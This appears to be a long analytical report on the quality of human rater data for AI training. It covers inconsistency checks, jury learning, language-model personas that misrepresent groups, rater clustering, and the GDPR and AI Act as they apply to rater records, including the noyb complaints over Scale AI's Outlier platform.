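| Non-attitude | The rater has no view but has to answer | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the task or the scale | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
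| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 repeated judgments that differed by at least 15 points. They called 25 of them non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artifacts and one a genuine preference. These proportions don't describe PRISM as a whole, because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases. They matched the prompt, the answer and the model, but not the rest of the conversation, so the same cheerful greeting could reasonably score lower in one conversation than in another.

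Estimates of how common inconsistency is depend on the method. Ghafouri and colleagues counted a pair of similar prompts as inconsistent if the same person had scored them at least 15 points apart. Their main table lists 19.9% of pairs as inconsistent for PRISM and 35.7% for PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. An appendix that counts far more PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold gives 54.9%. The typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, so the problem is not limited to a few bad raters.

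A rater who scores two similar prompts differently may be responding to a real difference between them. In PluriHarms, the researchers judged three pairs of prompts to be equivalent, yet raters scored the two prompts in a pair more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. Both prompts in one pair asked, in different words, for ways to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One rater scored the first 100 and the second 0, but raters on average also scored the first 15 points higher, perhaps because, for example, it explicitly mentioned ignoring alarms.

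In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The greater leniency of inconsistent raters suggests that their inconsistency is not just harmless noise.

But the measure behind these figures compares the variance of a person's scores within one theme, such as animal cruelty, with the variance expected from a random selection of that person's scores. It does not use repeated items. Suppose the random variance is 1,000 for two raters. One scores five animal cruelty prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, from mildest to worst, which gives a variance of 1,000 and a ratio of 1. The other scores them 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100, for a ratio of 0.06. By this measure the first rater has no stable view, though both ranked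 the prompts identically and neither contradicted themselves. The second rater is also much stricter, and strict raters have less room to spread their scores, so some of the 13-point gap may come from the measure itself.

The 18.6% figure also seems to add two separate results together. The appendix describes a simulation with panels of five raters, in which the verdicts on 17 of PluriHarms' 150 prompts changed when the panels included only consistent raters, and 11 changed when they included only inconsistent ones. Filtering out inconsistent raters would change only the first 17, or about 11%. Some close verdicts would probably change even if the developer dropped half the raters at random, but the simulation did not test this.

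Rater provenance did little to predict who would be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues tested race, gender, age, education, income, politics and several psychological traits in PluriHarms, and none had a statistically significant effect at the 5% level. In their model, differences between raters account for about 11% of the remaining variation in the ratio, and differences between harm themes for about 51%. With only 97 raters, they could have missed small effects. Still, a developer could not use these traits to screen out inconsistent people in advance, and would do better to look at which harm themes produce inconsistent ratings.

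### Does inconsistency prove that a rater is wrong?

A careful person may choose differently the second time because two answers are nearly equal. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a good test because participants judged answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT themselves. Ten of them returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called an answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, this gap could be due to chance, but we would expect it if close calls are less stable.

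Repeating a question can't identify spam on its own. If a rater independently chooses one of two answers with probability p each time, the two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)².

| Rater | Choices match, same order | Choices match, answers swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, clear difference (p = 0.95) | 91% | 91% |
| Careful, close call (p = 0.6) | 52% | 52% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% |
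| Always clicks the left-hand answer | 100% | 0% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 100% |

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that raters whose choices match only about half the time when they see the same item again are probably giving non-attitudes, or answers with no real opinion behind them. That inference is safe only if the repeated items have a clear answer, because on close calls a careful rater is almost indistinguishable from one who clicks at random. The test also misses raters who always pick the longer answer without reading either, since their repeated choices always match.

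An unstable choice can also be useful. A rater who would pick one answer 60% of the time has a weak preference, which the Bradley-Terry formula can represent as a small gap in scores. Discarding all such labels would leave a reward model with only the easy comparisons and no information about which pairs are close.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, put the ambiguity into a formula:

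P(choices match) = 1/2 + η × (1 − δ) / 2

Here η is the share of items the rater considers seriously, and δ measures how unstable the rater's serious answers are. If 90% of a rater's choices match when items are repeated, the rater may be fully attentive with slightly unstable preferences (η = 1, δ = 0.2), or may have perfectly stable preferences and ignore a fifth of the items (η = 0.8, δ = 0). Repeats alone can't distinguish these two cases. Liu, Wang and colleagues expect δ to be small for a committed rater. But if the ten participants above were fully attentive, their match rate of 68% would imply a δ of 0.64.

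### Comparing the checks

Liu, Wang and colleagues nevertheless favor repeats over having an expert review a sample of labels, with good reason. If 60% of people prefer one answer and the expert is an ordinary member of that population, an attentive rater will agree with the expert 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, and a random clicker 50%. Telling the two apart at two standard errors would take about 2,500 reviewed labels. If 95% of people prefer the same answer, the attentive rater will agree with the expert 91% of the time, and about half a dozen labels are enough. For three real preference datasets in which most comparisons were close, Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that even an ideal expert test would need 100 to 500 labels per rater to detect partial inattention. Repeats avoid this problem when people disagree with one another but each would give the same answer again.

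Repeated items are also fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. On a $5,000 project, repeating 5% adds $250. They suggest a minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but this gives only a rough score. With 20 repeats, a rater whose true match rate is 68% could easily score anywhere from 47% to 89%. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a study that reversed the order of the two responses and waited a substantial time before each repeat. Each repeat rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale.

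Gold items catch raters whose habits make them look consistent. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that a good gold item has a nearly certain answer and looks like ordinary work. In the paper's experiments on Prolific, such items revealed raters' behavior better than traditional survey checks that tell people which option to select. Raters can spot these checks and pay attention only to them.

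Even when an answer is nearly certain, careful raters can make honest mistakes, so the pass mark matters. If careful raters get each gold item right 97% of the time, 26% of them will miss at least one out of ten. A pass mark of eight out of ten would let through 99.7% of careful raters and only 5% of random clickers. But a careful rater who honestly disagrees with the official answer on 30% of such items would pass only 38% of the time. The items therefore need answers that no group of careful raters would dispute. The study of LLM homogeneity included pairs of identical responses for raters to recognize, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues used deliberately spoiled answers for the same purpose.

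The timing of disagreements can reveal a change in how raters work. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examined labels for political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. In every batch, raters often disagreed about whether a text was negative or neutral, which suggests that the texts were ambiguous. In later batches, disagreement rose across all pairs of labels at once. The researchers attribute this rise partly to "autopilot labelling" and partly to raters working at different times. An auditor needs the batch and date of each label to tell these two patterns apart. Speed alone is weaker evidence because raters also get faster with practice.

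Written reasons come closest to showing why someone disagreed. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, raters reviewed their disagreements and classified them as compatible answers, differences of interpretation or errors. Many were compatible answers, and most of the rest were differences of interpretation. Such a review takes a lot of time, and raters may be reluctant to call their own labels errors.

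| Check | What it catches | Who can fail it honestly | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold items | Random and fixed clicking | Raters who dispute the official answer | Raters who recognize the items |
| Repeats with answers swapped | Random clicking, always choosing one side | Careful raters on close calls | Any fixed rule about content or length |
| Timing | Rushing, fatigue | Fast, experienced raters | Raters who wait before clicking |
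| Written reasons | Misreadings, answers with no basis | People who write poorly or in a second language | Reasons written by a chatbot |

Some of these checks are impossible when ordinary users supply the labels, as when ChatGPT shows someone two answers and asks which is better. The company can't choose the user's questions or ask for the same comparison twice. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes taking the two answers from models of different strength. If attentive users prefer the stronger model 70% of the time, someone who picks it only half the time is probably clicking at random. About 25 choices are enough to separate those two rates by two standard errors. However, a user who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style would also look inattentive, so this method too mistakes some dissent for spam.

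Combining several kinds of evidence is safer than relying on one check, and Fleisig and colleagues recommend using timing records and test questions when analyzing labels. Suppose that 15% of raters are spammers, and that 60% of spammers but only 5% of honest raters fail the test questions. A rater who fails has a 68% chance of being a spammer, which is too low to justify dismissal. If half of spammers and a tenth of honest raters also work suspiciously fast, and the two signs are independent within each group, a rater who does both has a 91% chance of being a spammer. Disagreement with the majority would add little, since most of the spammers in DICES disagreed with others about as often as honest raters did.

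## Can rater backgrounds be used without encoding stereotypes?

If an audit shows that two groups of raters label differently and that spam doesn't explain the gap, the developer has several remedies. Each is based on a different assumption about why the raters disagree.

| Remedy | What it assumes | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the instructions and relabel | Raters misread the question or lacked a rule | A vendor that taught its raters a different standard |
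| Drop one rater's labels | There is evidence of carelessness besides dissent, such as failed gold items | A careless rater |
| Collect more labels | Mistakes differ from rater to rater | Honest slips and small samples |
| Reweight raters | The raters in each group resemble the members who are absent | A pool whose mix differs from the users' |
| Keep separate labels by group | Members of a group mostly agree with each other | Large differences of values between groups |
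| Model each rater | Each rater gives enough labels to learn from | Differences of values that cut across groups |

Reweighting does little about a biased vendor. Suppose vendor A's raters choose the longer answer 58% of the time and vendor B's raters choose it 66% of the time, and gold items show that only vendor A's raters meet the developer's standard. If each vendor supplies half the labels, the overall rate is 62%. Counting vendor B's labels half as much lowers it only to about 61%. Correcting vendor B's instructions addresses the cause, and relabelling a sample shows whether the correction worked.

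Buying more labels from the same pool doesn't cure carelessness either, because the new labels will contain the same share of careless ones.

A real difference of values is harder to handle. In the earlier example about disciplining a pet, 80% of urban raters and 40% of rural raters preferred a refusal. Half the raters but only a fifth of the users were urban. The developer can count each urban rater as 0.4 of a person and each rural rater as 1.6, which lowers the share preferring a refusal from 60% to the users' 48%. Because the weights are unequal, the 200 raters provide about as much information as 147 equally weighted ones.

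A model that gives everyone the more popular answer would disappoint 48% of users. With separate labels for each group, the developer could show urban users the refusal and rural users the advice, which would disappoint 36%. But 40% of rural users would then get an unwanted answer because of where they live. Separate labels like those NUTMEG produces carry this risk whenever a developer uses them to decide what an individual sees.

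### Choosing a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, argue that clearer instructions won't settle questions such as what counts as harassment, because people will go on disagreeing about them. Their method requires the developer to state whose judgments count. It works as follows:

1. The developer collects labels along with a code for each rater and the characteristics that raters report about themselves. The test dataset had 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 raters. Five people scored each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic).
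2. The developer trains a model to predict the score that each rater would give a new comment. The model combines a language model with the kind of software that recommends films, and it borrows information from similar raters when someone has given few labels.
3. The developer fills 12 seats by describing who should sit in each one, for example a Black woman or a conservative of any background.
4. For each seat, the software picks a matching rater at random from the dataset. It then predicts the 12 scores and averages them.
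5. The software repeats step 4 with 100 different juries and takes the median of their averages. A result of 1 or more counts as toxic.

Suppose six jury seats go to a group whose predicted scores average 1.4, and six to a group whose scores average 0.5. The jury's average is 0.95, so the comment stays up. Moving one seat to the first group raises the average to 1.03, and the comment comes down. The software can search for the smallest change in seats that reverses the verdict, which shows how much the verdict depends on who sits on the jury.

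The case for jury learning is that developers already choose a jury without saying so. Under majority vote, the largest group in the rater pool usually wins, and on average 74% of a comment's raters in this dataset were white. A developer who has to fill the jury's seats must at least notice the choice. Gordon and colleagues want companies to publish their juries so that users can object to them, much as lawyers can object when the other side removes a juror. Developers could also fill seats by expertise instead of demographics, such as by reserving them for doctors with particular training when the question is medical.

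Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to fill a jury for a hypothetical platform, and could analyze 16 of the results. Non-white members held roughly three quarters of the seats on these juries, 2.9 times their original share, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times the original. On average, 13.6% of the juries' decisions differed from those of an ordinary classifier. The changed verdicts tended to be on more contentious comments, about which two raters chosen at random disagreed 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the rest.

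The 13.6% figure doesn't measure whether the new decisions were better. The comparison also changed both the model and the jury, so some decisions may have changed because the jury model predicts scores more accurately than the ordinary classifier.

A developer could also misuse the method to get the result it wants, because the search for the smallest change that flips a verdict identifies which seat to reassign. Committing to a jury before looking at any verdicts would help. Gordon and colleagues also warn that a company might blame the jury for decisions that remain the company's responsibility.

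### When a group average misdescribes its members

Reserving a seat for "a woman" or "a conservative" risks the ecological fallacy, which here means treating one person as the average of their group. Suppose two groups of equal size rate an answer's harmfulness from 0 to 100. Their average scores are 55 and 45, and the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20.

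The two curves overlap by 80%. In the lower-scoring group, 31% of people give a score above 55, the other group's average. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one from the lower-scoring group gives the higher score 36% of the time. Guessing the overall average of 50 for everybody will typically be off by 20.6 points, and guessing each person's group average will typically be off by 20.0.

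If we pick a panel of 12 people from each group and average each panel's scores, the panel from the higher-scoring group has the higher average 89% of the time. The 10-point gap can therefore help a developer compare panels, even though it is nearly useless for predicting one person's score.

Jury learning avoids the crudest version of the fallacy because it predicts each juror separately and shows how that juror compares with the rest of the group. Most of its improvement over an ordinary classifier also comes from information about individual raters, not their groups. The ordinary classifier's predictions differed from a rater's actual score by 0.90 points on average. The error fell to 0.81 for a version of the jury model given only the rater's groups, and to 0.61 for the full version, which was also given the rater's identity. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a single verdict can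 still hide disagreement within a group.

They didn't test a version that used each rater's identity but not their groups. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) came close to this test in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using 5,002 raters from the same dataset. One model had a separate component for each rater. A second added a shared component for each group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34. A third had the same structure as the second, but the researchers shuffled the raters among the groups at random.

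If real groups carried extra information, the model given them should have beaten the model given shuffled groups, but the two scored about the same. For women's labels, the F1 scores were 62.2 with no groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled ones. For men's, they were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. Zhang and Çöltekin's criticism that single traits are too crude still applies. But the two experiments are fairly consistent with each other. A rater's groups help prediction somewhat when nothing else is known about the person, and add little once the model has the person's own labels. A developer may therefore need group data to select raters, but not to predict their labels.

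### Asking a language model to speak for a group

A developer short of raters could tell a language model to answer as, say, a college-educated conservative woman. This needs no recruitment and costs very little, but the simulated answers can badly misrepresent the group.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (*When Synthetic Users Fail*, 2026) compared four models' answers with those of real respondents in two large surveys, one of Americans and one covering 63 countries. They gave each model the profiles of about 100 respondents per question and asked it to predict their answers. They then calculated how much of the variation a trait explained in the real answers and in the simulated ones.

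| Question | Comparison | Real people | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in banks | Variation explained by politics | About 1.5% | Up to 67% |
| Men's and women's roles | Variation explained by politics | About 10% | 60% to 69% |
| Whether government should provide for people | Gap between education levels | Under 5 points | 74 points |

Among real Americans, the share with a great deal of confidence in banks ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. A developer who relied on the simulation would conclude that Americans are divided over confidence in banks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in the study, typically made gaps between groups about two and a half times too large. It also misidentified the most extreme group in half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones.

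The models also predicted individuals poorly. On the international survey, they were right 17% to 25% of the time when they had to give a single answer, while picking the most common answer among people with similar profiles was right 39% of the time. Newer models may do better, but size alone didn't help, since the larger model in both families exaggerated group differences more on these single-answer questions.

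*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports the opposite problem, that simulated answers are often very similar for groups that differ substantially among humans. Both errors can occur when a model gives the most typical answer for each profile. If 60% of one group and 40% of another agree with a statement, this turns a 20-point gap into a 100-point gap. If the figures are 90% and 60%, everyone in both simulated groups agrees, and the 30-point gap disappears.

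That can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues also found large simulated gaps where real groups barely differed. When asked for percentages instead of a single answer, the models reproduced the overall spread of American opinion much better, but they usually still exaggerated the differences between groups.

The typical answer may also reflect an outsider's idea of the group. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compares four models' answers with those of group members and of outsiders imitating them, using 3,200 recruited participants. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it focused on being unable to see the crowds at the border. Models answering as a non-binary person often described people ignoring their pronouns,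 whereas real participants pointed out that non-binary people don't all use the same ones. Across 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five possible positions.

Two other audits support the same conclusion. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested five models and found that two produced simulated opinions that were further from real survey answers than a random baseline. *A Tale of Two Identities* compared 1,512 AI-written personas with human-written descriptions and found that the AI-written ones emphasized race disproportionately.

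The evidence is weaker for the kind of work raters do. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found no outsider effect when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic or to rephrase it positively, because identity made little difference to anyone's answers. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) reports no strong demographic bias in AI labels. Disagreement among the raters was by far the best predictor of a model disagreeing with a rater. The paper also notes that using AI can spare people from reading hateful material.

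None of this is an argument against recording what real raters say. If a rural rater prefers the refusal, the record shows that preference, and an auditor can see how many others agree. A simulated rural rater reflects what the training text associates with rural people. If a developer fills a gap in its rater pool with simulated members of the missing group, the dataset will look more diverse even though nobody asked the group anything. Jury learning falls somewhere in between, because it predicts scores that nobody gave but does so using labels from identifiable people.

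### Learning from what raters do

If a person's own labels are the best guide to that person's judgments, a developer could use them directly. Orlikowski and colleagues found that models trained with rater IDs came closer than text-only models to the real spread of answers on contentious texts. Simulated personas tend to lose that variety within groups. But a dataset can have thousands of raters, some of whom give too few labels to train a useful separate model. According to *Beyond Majority Voting*, one well-known hate speech dataset had more than 8,000 raters, and in a dataset about emotions, some raters labelled as few as three texts while others labelled 4,800.

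Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. An AI model reads some of a rater's labels and writes a short description of the values that might explain them. For instance, it might write that the rater tolerates swearing but objects to jokes about religion. A second model then uses the description to predict the rater's other labels.

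The researchers measured how much each kind of information improved predictions for raters the second model had not seen in training. In the four largest datasets, the descriptions kept over 70% of the useful information in the labels. Demographics generally added little, except in a survey of political opinions that included party affiliation. Because the descriptions are readable, a rater could in principle correct a wrong one. However, an AI model that infers someone's values from a few clicks can also stereotype that person.

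A developer can also group raters by behavior instead of background. The method in *Beyond Majority Voting* has four steps:

1. For every pair of raters, calculate how well they agree on the items both have labelled.
2. Treat low agreement as distance, so that raters who often agree are close together.
3. Use a standard clustering algorithm to sort the raters into a few groups.
4. Take a majority vote within each group and keep the groups' answers separate.

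One study sorted 11 raters of Nigerian Pidgin texts into groups of three, three and five. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, classifiers trained on such groups outperformed those based on individual raters or on a single majority vote. But the researchers scored the final predictions against majority labels, so these results don't show that the groups preserved minority views.

The method also needs raters to have labeled many of the same items. Two raters who would agree 80% of the time in the long run may share only five items. In that case, there is a 26% chance that they will agree on three or fewer and look much less alike than they are.

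Sorensen and colleagues avoid this requirement by assigning each rater to whichever of a few value descriptions best predicts that rater's labels. Just two groups kept 60% of the useful information in the chatbot safety data and 51% in the political survey, and they predicted labels better than the best demographic grouping of similar size. Groups worked less well for hate speech and moral judgments, where people may disagree in too many different ways.

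*Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a reason to group raters by their behavior rather than their demographics for sexism labels. The association between raters' labels and any demographic trait was at most 0.13, and less than 0.07 for gender or age, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Grouping by demographics would have put raters who disagreed together and separated raters who agreed.

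Besides letting spammers form their own group, behavioral grouping produces groups with no description, which are hard to defend in public. If a company tells its users that half the jury are women, they can argue about whether that is fair, but they have no basis for judging a jury described as having "six members of cluster 2."

Asking about relevant beliefs or experience is often simpler. If urban and rural raters disagree about disciplining pets, the difference may come from who has trained a working dog. The developer can ask every rater about that directly and group them by their answers instead of by where they live. The questions have to be specific to the task, though, and choosing them takes knowledge of why people disagree. In the Reddit study by Henderson and colleagues, deliberately drawing on more varied kinds of personal disclosure did not give the best predictions, so it is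 unclear which facts about a person matter most.

### Keeping group data for audits

If a developer rejects these alternatives and records no backgrounds at all, minority views could disappear without anyone noticing. In the jury learning study, the ordinary classifier missed Asian raters' scores by 0.83 points on average and Black raters' scores by 1.12. The model of individual raters reduced these errors to 0.62 and 0.65. Without a record of race, nobody could have seen that the ordinary classifier was less accurate for Black raters than for Asian raters, or checked that the second model had nearly closed that gap.

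The individual approach, which keeps every rater's labels separate, can preserve minority views without asking about anyone's race or religion, but only if the raters include members of the minority. If a group makes up 2% of the pool and each item goes to five raters at random, 90% of items will have no rater from that group. A developer with no background data can't discover this, and modelling can't recover the missing opinions.

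The sensible compromise is to use group data to check labels and recruit raters, but not to predict how individuals will label. The developer stores backgrounds apart from the training data, compares average errors across groups, and reports the spread within each group. If a group's average error is high, the developer recruits more of its members or examines the instructions, but doesn't adjust anyone's labels to match the group.

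Results from Wang and colleagues are consistent with using rater backgrounds to audit group labels rather than to predict individual ones. Background information barely helped their models predict individuals' labels, but it reduced the average squared error in predicting a group's share of "offensive" labels from 0.263 to 0.235. Restricting group data to audits doesn't entirely prevent stereotyping, since an auditor can still treat a gap as a defect in the group.

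### Categories that don't fit

Even an audit needs categories, and those that work in one country may not work in another. Chen and colleagues could give the models each American's race and party, but their profiles for the 63-country survey contained neither. "Conservative" would also mean something different in Ohio, Iran and Japan. When Orlikowski and colleagues combined five datasets, the only traits recorded in all five were age, gender, race and education. Every rater was from the United States, and datasets from other regions didn't record the same set of traits.

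Single categories also miss how traits combine. As Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues put it, being a man means something different depending on the man's education. But more detailed categories soon contain too few people. The jury learning test data had 11,262 raters but only 54 conservative Hispanic men, and the researchers had to leave out about 4% of the seats moderators requested because too few raters had the right combination of traits. The 5,002 raters in the shuffling experiment included 23 non-binary people, too few to establish how well any model predicted their labels.

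Records of raters' backgrounds can be inconsistent, and people can misread the categories. The jury learning paper lists 6,077 men and 6,985 women in its test data, which is 1,800 more people than the total, so some raters apparently appear under both headings. Two of the 18 moderators used the "Other" option to mean that anyone could fill a jury seat, when it meant people who had described themselves as "Other."

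Letting raters choose several categories, or describe themselves in their own words, would represent people of mixed background more accurately. Gordon and colleagues suggest that a developer could read these descriptions and pick individual jurors. That would be slow with thousands of raters, and a detailed description can make a person easy to identify.

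## What do privacy and labour law allow?

A record detailed enough to show how a group of raters differs from others may also identify individual raters. An early version of DICES-350, a chatbot safety dataset, had 123 raters. Two genders, three age bands, five ethnic categories and three levels of education make 90 combinations, an average of about 1.4 raters per combination.

If each rater fell into one of the 90 combinations at random, about 26% of them would have a unique combination. Adding one more field with five values, such as region, makes 450 combinations and raises that share to 76%. Real pools are spread less evenly, and the raters with unique combinations tend to come from the small groups that an audit most needs to study.

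A rater whose background is unique in a dataset can be identified only by someone who knows that she worked on the project. A stranger wouldn't know that, but coworkers may, and the vendor certainly does. If a project has only one Hispanic woman over 50 with a doctorate, her manager can use a file that lists backgrounds beside labels to see how she judged every political joke.

Persistent worker identifiers add to the risk because they link a rater's records across projects. One project might ask for a rater's age and region, a second for religion and a third for politics. Anyone with all three files can combine them if the rater has the same code in each. In *Mechanical Turk is Not Anonymous* (2013), Lease and colleagues showed that a worker's Mechanical Turk ID also led to the worker's public Amazon profile, which could include a name, product reviews and a wish list.

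Giving raters a new random code for each project breaks these links, but it also prevents some audits. For example, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk want to test whether strain from safety labelling carries over into later preference labels, which requires following each rater from one project to the next.

Some raters have already experienced privacy harms. Xia and colleagues (2017) surveyed 435 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, India and elsewhere, who described phishing, malware, stalking and unwanted profiling. The survey doesn't show how common these problems are among people who rate AI outputs. Vendors' records can also leak. Scale AI's public Google Docs included worker records as well as client manuals. Business Insider reported in 2025 that some listed workers' private email addresses, and that one spreadsheet sorted workers into those with high-quality work and those suspected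 of cheating. Anyone with the link could open the files.

### The complaints against Outlier

On October 27, 2026, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over Outlier, its platform for freelance raters. Two went to Austria's data protection authority and one each to those of France, Italy and the Netherlands. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* puts Outlier's workforce at more than 900,000 people. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that each complaint is on behalf of a single worker. The filings therefore don't establish how many people Outlier tracked.

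The first allegation is that Outlier's website tracked people while they worked and sent details to outside companies. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) says that the Dutch complaint relies on a capture of one worker's network traffic, which showed connections to LinkedIn, Google and the analytics service Fullstory, among others. The French complaint alleges that Fullstory logged cursor movements and typing. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report, mentions up to 19 trackers. It adds that the research group DiPLab found it could use the data to reconstruct a video of a whole work session. DiPLab helped noyb with the complaints, so it isn't a neutral source.

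The complaints also allege that workers had to send identity documents and face video to a verification company, Persona, and that Outlier repeated these checks without explanation, in breach of EU rules on biometric data. Four workers say they asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and never received an answer.

Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate." It said that it discloses its practices, that workers consent to them, and that it needs the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people correctly. The platform does have a problem with identity fraud. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, including Outlier accounts.

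Outlier's published policies confirm some of the data collection, but they do not show that it is unlawful. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy policy covers identity documents, selfies and facial measurements, and allows Scale to keep verification data for up to two years after a worker's last contact. On some projects, a separate tool takes a screenshot about once a minute, which may include personal messages or other browser tabs. Automated detections can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single screenshot.

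Scale's notice about the screen tool gives "legitimate interests" as the legal basis, which requires the company to weigh its needs against the worker's rights. The notice says Scale does not rely on consent, although the company's public response emphasized it. Workers may refuse the tool, but then they can't do paid sessions on projects that require it.

No regulator appears to have announced a decision by early December 2026. Scale has no main office in the EU, so no single authority takes the lead, and the four regulators could reach different conclusions. They would probably struggle to reject the complaints only because noyb organized them. McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints* describes a July 2026 decision in which the European Data Protection Board overruled a Belgian regulator that had dismissed another noyb complaint on that ground.

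An audit of label quality needs much less data than a full recording of someone's workday. Thomas Le Bonniec, a sociologist at DiPLab, told Reuters that Outlier workers had described bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, which allows about seven minutes per task even without sleep. To test whether the bonus made labels worse, an auditor would need to know which labels came from raters who were pursuing it and how long each task took. The auditor would not need records of what the raters typed or images of their faces.

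### Europe's rules on sensitive data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to information about any identifiable person. It therefore covers rater records even if they use codes instead of names, at least for anyone who can reasonably link the codes back to names. Raters can ask for a copy of their data, but Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* notes that they often don't know who they are labelling for.

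Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. The notes to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* list these categories as race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. Age, gender, education and professional qualifications are not on the list, but a company still needs a legal basis and a clear purpose to record them.

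The law gives the strictest protection to some of the most informative fields. An auditor may record a rater's gender fairly easily but needs a special justification to record the rater's politics. In the study by Sap and colleagues, attitudes and politics predicted offensiveness ratings far better than gender did.

Labels can also become sensitive data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that Article 9 of the GDPR covers information that reveals a protected trait indirectly. If a rater marks every joke about one religion as offensive, those labels might reveal the rater's faith. The risk is greater when software turns a rater's labels into a written description of their values.

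Explicit consent is one exception to the ban, but it counts only if people are free to refuse, and a rater who would lose work by leaving the religion question blank isn't very free to do so. The GDPR also has exceptions for research and statistics and for substantial public interest, both of which depend on safeguards in EU or national law.

The GDPR protects raters in the EU when a company outside the EU monitors their behavior there. It also covers the records of companies established in the EU, wherever the raters live. It often would not protect a rater in Kenya who works for an American vendor. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) quotes the Fairwork Project, which assesses working conditions, as finding "excessive surveillance" and a "culture of fear" at Sama, a vendor whose workers labeled disturbing text used to train ChatGPT. Kenya has its own data protection law,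 so a complaint about surveillance there would normally go to the Kenyan regulator.

### The AI Act's exception for detecting bias

The EU's AI Act provides one of the legal bases that the public interest exception requires. It originally let providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, process special category data to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced that rule with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The change took effect on July 27, 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

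The permission applies only where the processing is "strictly necessary." The European Commission had proposed the looser word "necessary," and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the Council and Parliament both raised the standard. A company must also meet six conditions, some of which would be awkward for an audit of raters.

| Condition in Article 4a | Likely effect on an audit of raters |
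|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, can't do the job | The auditor should first try fields such as vendor, expertise and timing |
| Limits on reuse, and strong security, including pseudonyms | Codes replace names, and the vendor can't reuse the data to assign work |
| Strict, documented control of access | Only a small team sees raters' backgrounds |
| No other party receives or accesses the data | A vendor may be unable to send raters' religions to the developer |
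| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends | A later audit may have to ask raters again |
| A written explanation of why the data were necessary | The auditor has to specify the suspected bias |

Article 4a doesn't mention raters, but it doesn't restrict whose data a company may use. The regulation's examples concern people whom an AI system assesses, such as applicants for public permits. Applying the article to raters seems plausible, since their labels can introduce bias into a system, but no court appears to have tested that reading.

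For systems outside the high-risk category, the suspected bias must also be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A bias that makes a moderation filter wrongly remove posts by Muslims could qualify if it came from the training labels, but a preference for long answers almost certainly would not. The article doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

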